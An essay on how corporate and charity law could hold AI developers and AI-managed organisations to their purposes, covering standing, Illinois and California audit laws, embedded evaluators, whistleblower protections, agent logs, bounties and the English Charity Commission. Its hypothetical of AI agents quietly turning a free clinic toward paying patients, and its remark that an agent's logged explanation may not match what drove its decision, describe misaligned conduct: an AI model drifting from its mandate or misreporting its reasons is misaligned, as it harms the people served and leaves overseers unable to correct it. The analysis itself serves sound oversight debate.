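*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (Gadinis, 2026) argues that corporate law already regulates AI. Its main example is Musk's suit against OpenAI, in which two founders invoked charitable purpose and fiduciary duty in a fight over how to develop a powerful technology. The suit shows that people will use these laws when the stakes are high. It is weaker evidence that the laws work, because the jury never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose.

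AI agents might also commit fewer of the wrongs fiduciary law was designed to prevent, because an agent has no property to sell to its company and no relatives on the board. *Self-Driving Corporations?* predicts that AI will reduce many of the ordinary costs of relying on other people to run a business, but that oversight at the top will become harder and carry more risk of liability. Northfield fits that prediction, since nobody stole anything but a vague instruction from the board cost the shareholders $600 million.

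Logs could make wrongdoing easier to prove. Human directors forget, and their minutes are often thin. A log can record which warning went to which director and when she opened it. Under Delaware's draft bill, an AI manager would have to document every action in a signed record, and the law would presume that it intended the foreseeable consequences. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Fiduciary Duty May Change in the Age of Quantum AI* suggests that new technology may let directors see risks more clearly, which could change what the law expects of them. But logs help only plaintiffs who can get them, and the explanation an agent writes down is not always what produced its decision.

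Owners can also replace a board without proving wrongdoing, which is probably the best remedy for Northfield. Suppose a fund bought 5 percent of the company at $28, which is 2.5 million shares, and persuaded the other shareholders to elect directors who would stop the expansion. If the price recovered to $40, the fund would make $30 million and keep all of it, whereas damages from a derivative suit would go to Northfield. The fund would also need much less information than it would for a suit, since the debt and the missing dividend are public. But votes do not help the minority in a founder-controlled company, and a charity usually has no outside voters.

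Regulators and injured people don't need a fiduciary claim. A customer poisoned by badly stored food could sue Northfield, and a food safety agency could inspect its warehouses and impose fines. California's suit against OpenAI likewise relies on business and nuisance law. After the historian Yuval Noah Harari criticized Argentina's plan for AI-run companies, the president's office, the Presidencia de la Nación, published a reply. It argued that the riskier these companies are, the more important it is that they have legal personality, so that victims can identify the assets behind them. That is a good answer to LoPucki on accidents, provided the company has enough money to pay.

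None of these claims would have protected Northfield's shareholders, because the expansion itself broke no law. They would do even less for a charity. Suppose AI agents ran the free clinic and gradually filled its appointments with paying patients to keep its accounts healthy. The poor residents who could no longer get an appointment would have no injury that a court would compensate and no board to vote out. They could complain to the attorney general, who would first have to notice the change, even though the clinic's accounts looked better every year.

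## What changes have been proposed, and which gap would each close?

Most proposals supply only one of the three things an enforcer needs, and one is seldom enough. Suppose a state required every large charity to hire an independent auditor each year to compare its work with its stated purpose. The free clinic's auditor publishes figures showing that 4 percent of its patients were treated free last year, down from 90 percent when it opened. The trustees change nothing. The town's residents have no standing to sue. The attorney general has standing, but only one part-time employee to oversee every charity in the state.

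If the state then let any ten residents sue, they would have standing and a report to rely on. Winning would restore free appointments but produce no money, so a lawyer paid a percentage of the award would earn nothing. The residents could probably find a lawyer if the clinic also had to pay the legal fees of those who won, although the fees would come out of the money the doctor left for patients.

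The table shows which condition each proposal mainly supplies, and whether it is in force.

| Proposal | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Named enforcers for purpose trusts | Standing | Law in many states |
| Contractual rights to sue | Standing | Available to any donor who bargains for them |
| Suits by local residents, with permission | Standing | Law in England and Wales |
| Annual audits of AI developers | Information | Illinois law, from January 1, 2028 |
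| Registration of AI auditors | Information | California law, from January 1, 2029 |
| Evaluators embedded in AI companies | Information | Voluntary, since autumn 2026 |
| Protection for AI whistleblowers | Information | California law since January 1, 2026, and Illinois law from 2027 |
| Preserved agent logs | Information | Delaware draft bill of June 2026 |
| Bounties and private monitors for charities | Incentive | Academic proposals |
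| Charges on AI developers to fund oversight | Incentive | Illinois law, from 2027 |
| A dedicated charity regulator | All three | Law in England and Wales, and an academic proposal in the United States since 1960 |

### Naming someone who can sue

A purpose trust can name an enforcer who may sue its trustees, as Anthropic's does. Under section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code, a court can appoint one if the trust document names nobody. In Jersey, an island with a large trust industry, a noncharitable purpose trust is invalid unless its terms provide for an enforcer, who cannot also be a trustee.

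The same idea could work for the memberless companies that Bayern described. Delaware allows an LLC's operating agreement to give rights to outsiders, so a founder could authorize a university to enforce the company's purpose before leaving. But a founder who wants no supervision will name nobody, or a friend. To prevent this, legislators could refuse to register an AI-managed company without an independent enforcer. Enforcers seldom appear as plaintiffs in reported cases, so it is hard to say how much they achieve. Trustees may behave well because someone is watching, or enforcers may do very little.

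Donors can also create standing by contract. They can reserve the right to sue, which the foundation in the University of Bridgeport case failed to do. Or they can use a gift over, a clause that passes the money to another charity if the first one breaks the conditions. The doctor could have provided that the endowment would go to a hospital in the next town if the clinic treated fewer than half its patients free for two years running. The hospital would then have a property interest to sue over, a clear test of whether the condition was broken, and up to $10 million to gain.

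Such a clause could make the clinic lose its endowment if the government began paying for everyone's care and no patient needed free treatment. Courts can reduce that danger by modifying conditions that no longer work because circumstances have changed. The larger limit is that the clause helps only donors who think of it in advance, and Musk, for example, had no signed agreement with OpenAI.

Relators and most donors depend on an attorney general's permission or on their state's case law. The Charities Act 2011 in England and Wales offers a wider model. Anyone with an interest in a charity, or any two residents of the area a local charity serves, may sue over its administration if the Charity Commission, the national regulator, authorizes the case. If the Commission refuses, they can ask a High Court judge. Two residents could try to sue over the clinic even if the regulator didn't want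 the case to proceed. The permission stage is meant to stop weak claims before the charity has spent much on its defense, which addresses the usual objection that public suits would harass trustees.

### Audits and auditors

In early July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the first American law that requires independent audits of AI developers, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The audit requirement applies to companies that train very large models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, such a company must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own published plan for preventing catastrophes. California and New York have no equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to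 regulate frontier AI* (2026).

The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and send one to the state within 30 days of receiving it. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the act gives private people no right to sue. If an auditor found that a developer had skipped half its planned safety tests and the attorney general did nothing, people who read about the failure in the published report couldn't use the act to correct it.

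The report might help shareholders more. Under the act, a developer that fails to follow its own plan breaks the law. Directors who read an auditor's finding of such a failure and knowingly did nothing could face an oversight claim, and the finding would be a much clearer red flag than anything in the second Boeing case. Shareholders could also cite it as a credible basis for inspecting records. But the audits cover only catastrophic risk, so they would not reveal that a public benefit corporation had neglected its purpose. A company like Northfield, which uses AI agents but doesn't train large models, would not need an audit.

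Developers choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Illinois bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. California has tried to regulate auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and nobody may then sell a covered AI audit without registering. An auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, and the state can remove auditors that break the rules from the registry and refer them to the attorney general.

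Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion law, SB 813, in September 2026. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California to set up a system by January 1, 2028, for designating expert organizations to assess AI risks, but it does not require companies to hire one. In a suit over harm caused by AI, an audit that met the state's standards would be relevant evidence but would not settle the case. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but has no registry of auditors. No developer has yet undergone an audit under the Illinois law, so there is no evidence of how well it works.

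### Evaluators inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside an AI company and report on its safety. In September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI agreed days later. By early October both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

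Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Anthropic later gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the same access as employees. According to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and compared them with the permanent teams of examiners at large banks.

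On November 16, the day California sued it, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the research teams and can choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* makes a criticism that matters more for fiduciary duties, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

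The terms do offer some protection. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence before it publishes anything learned from employees, but it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses. Even limited access can be useful. METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack took six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the evidence, yet it gave the public a detailed account. By contrast, Bonta says his subpoena produced little more than published material.

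Because these arrangements are voluntary, a company can decline to renew them. An evaluator who finds that directors ignored a danger also has no standing to sue them, so someone else would have to act on the report.

### Whistleblowers and logs

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents at AI developers. Employers may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. A judge can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins a retaliation case. Illinois has adopted very similar protections.

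Neither state lists outside evaluators among the people employees may tell. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them over how they communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Legislators could add evaluators to their lists. Companies would object that trade secrets might reach competitors, but evaluators already sign confidentiality agreements.

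These laws do little about a nonprofit that gradually abandons its mission without risking catastrophe. An employee who saw this happening would have to rely on general whistleblower laws, which mostly protect reports of illegal conduct. And as AI agents take over the work, fewer employees remain who might notice.

Logs could replace some of that lost testimony. Delaware's draft bill would require AI-managed companies to keep their records, but it would not cover Northfield, an ordinary corporation. A broader law could require any company that lets agents commit its money to keep their logs for, say, seven years, enough to cover four years of drift and the three years allowed for a lawsuit. Companies would object to the cost and to storing customers' private data, but legislators could address much of that by limiting the duty to decisions above a certain value. The legislature would also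 have to add the logs to the list of records in section 220 to give shareholders the right to see them.

### Paying people to sue

A statute can let judges order the losing side to pay the winner's lawyers, and California has long had one for cases that enforce important public rights. Lawyers may settle for a token reform just to collect a fee, but judges can reject such settlements, as Delaware judges did in merger suits.

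A bounty rewards the plaintiff personally. Under the federal False Claims Act, a private person who sues over fraud against the government usually receives 15 to 30 percent of the recovery, and she can continue the case if the government declines to take over. A similar law for charities would let private plaintiffs bring cases that attorneys general neglect. If the clinic's trustees had misspent $1.5 million, a 20 percent bounty would be $300,000. If they had spent the money honestly but on the wrong patients, there might be no recovery and so no bounty.

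A state could pay bounties out of penalties instead. Twenty percent of Illinois's maximum penalty for a first violation would be $200,000, which may not make up for a lost job at an AI company. Illinois currently puts these penalties into a fund run by the attorney general.

In 1999 the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne proposed that charities hire private monitoring companies and give them standing to sue. The companies would also have access to records and, because they are paid, a reason to act. However, trustees would probably pick a monitor that gave them little trouble, so the idea needs rules like those for auditors.

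### Charging the organizations that need watching

Governments can also pay officials to oversee organizations and charge those organizations for the cost. Illinois will charge each large AI developer a share of the cost of administering the state's new act. California's agreement with OpenAI requires the nonprofit to pay for certain reviews.

Charging charities is more controversial, because donors gave the money for something else. The amounts could be small, though. The Charity Commission for England and Wales had a budget of £33.4 million in the year to March 2026 and regulated charities with a combined income of about £107 billion. A levy to cover its whole budget would cost them about 3 pence for every £100 of income:

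£33.4 million ÷ £107 billion ≈ 0.03 percent

At the same rate, an American state whose charities took in $10 billion would raise about $3 million. That would pay for perhaps 20 employees, more than most of the offices that Lott and her colleagues surveyed had. A regulator funded this way might grow too close to the large charities that paid most of its budget, but that risk is smaller if legislators set the levy and charities can't withhold it.

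### A regulator with no other job

In 1960 the law professor Kenneth Karst proposed that American states create independent boards to supervise charities. England and Wales already had such a board, the Charity Commission, which is the best available test of the idea. It can investigate charities, disqualify trustees and bring in outside managers. Unlike a state attorney general, who may run for governor and also has to deal with matters such as consumer fraud, the Commission works only on charities.

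The Charity Commission's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) lists 171,112 registered charities and 443 people on the Commission's payroll, eight of them board members. Excluding the board members, that is about 393 charities per employee, compared with roughly 2,800 in the American survey of 2013 and 2014. During the year the Commission opened 69 statutory inquiries, its most serious kind of investigation, and disqualified trustees 25 times.

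One of its campaigns dealt with a problem much like drift. Some local councils had forgotten that parks, concert halls and other property they managed belonged to charities, and had disposed of some of it without the consent they needed. The Commission found 404 council-run charities that had not filed their accounts and began writing to the councils' chief executives in November 2024. By December 2025 the number had fallen to 186. Filing accounts doesn't prove that a charity has returned to its purpose, but elected officials have little reason to do this kind of routine work because it brings few headlines.

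The Commission is also slow. In March 2018 it opened an inquiry into Mountain of Fire and Miracle Ministries International, a church whose governance had not kept pace with its growth, and it published the report in October 2025. The Charity Commission's *Casework and registrations data* shows that open cases about concerns rose from 1,367 in spring 2025 to 1,833 in early 2026. *Charity Commission caseload issues continue*, by the law firm Stone King, describes falling response rates that charities across the sector are noticing. The chief executive, David Holdsworth, concedes that responses are often slower than the Commission wants. The ombudsman who handles complaints about public bodies has criticized the Commission over two cases, and the Commission has started a judge-led review of how it handled them.

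The government has agreed to increase the Commission's funding by about 25 percent on average over three years, which should help with delays. The money will not change how much the Commission leaves to trustees, since Holdsworth has said it is not the Commission's job to second-guess trustees who make difficult decisions lawfully. If the clinic cut its free care and recorded a sensible financial reason, the Commission might well accept that. It would have a stronger case against the cosmetic surgery, which falls outside the clinic's purpose, but someone would have to report it. The Commission received 594 whistleblowing reports last year, but a clinic run by AI agents would have few employees who could make one.
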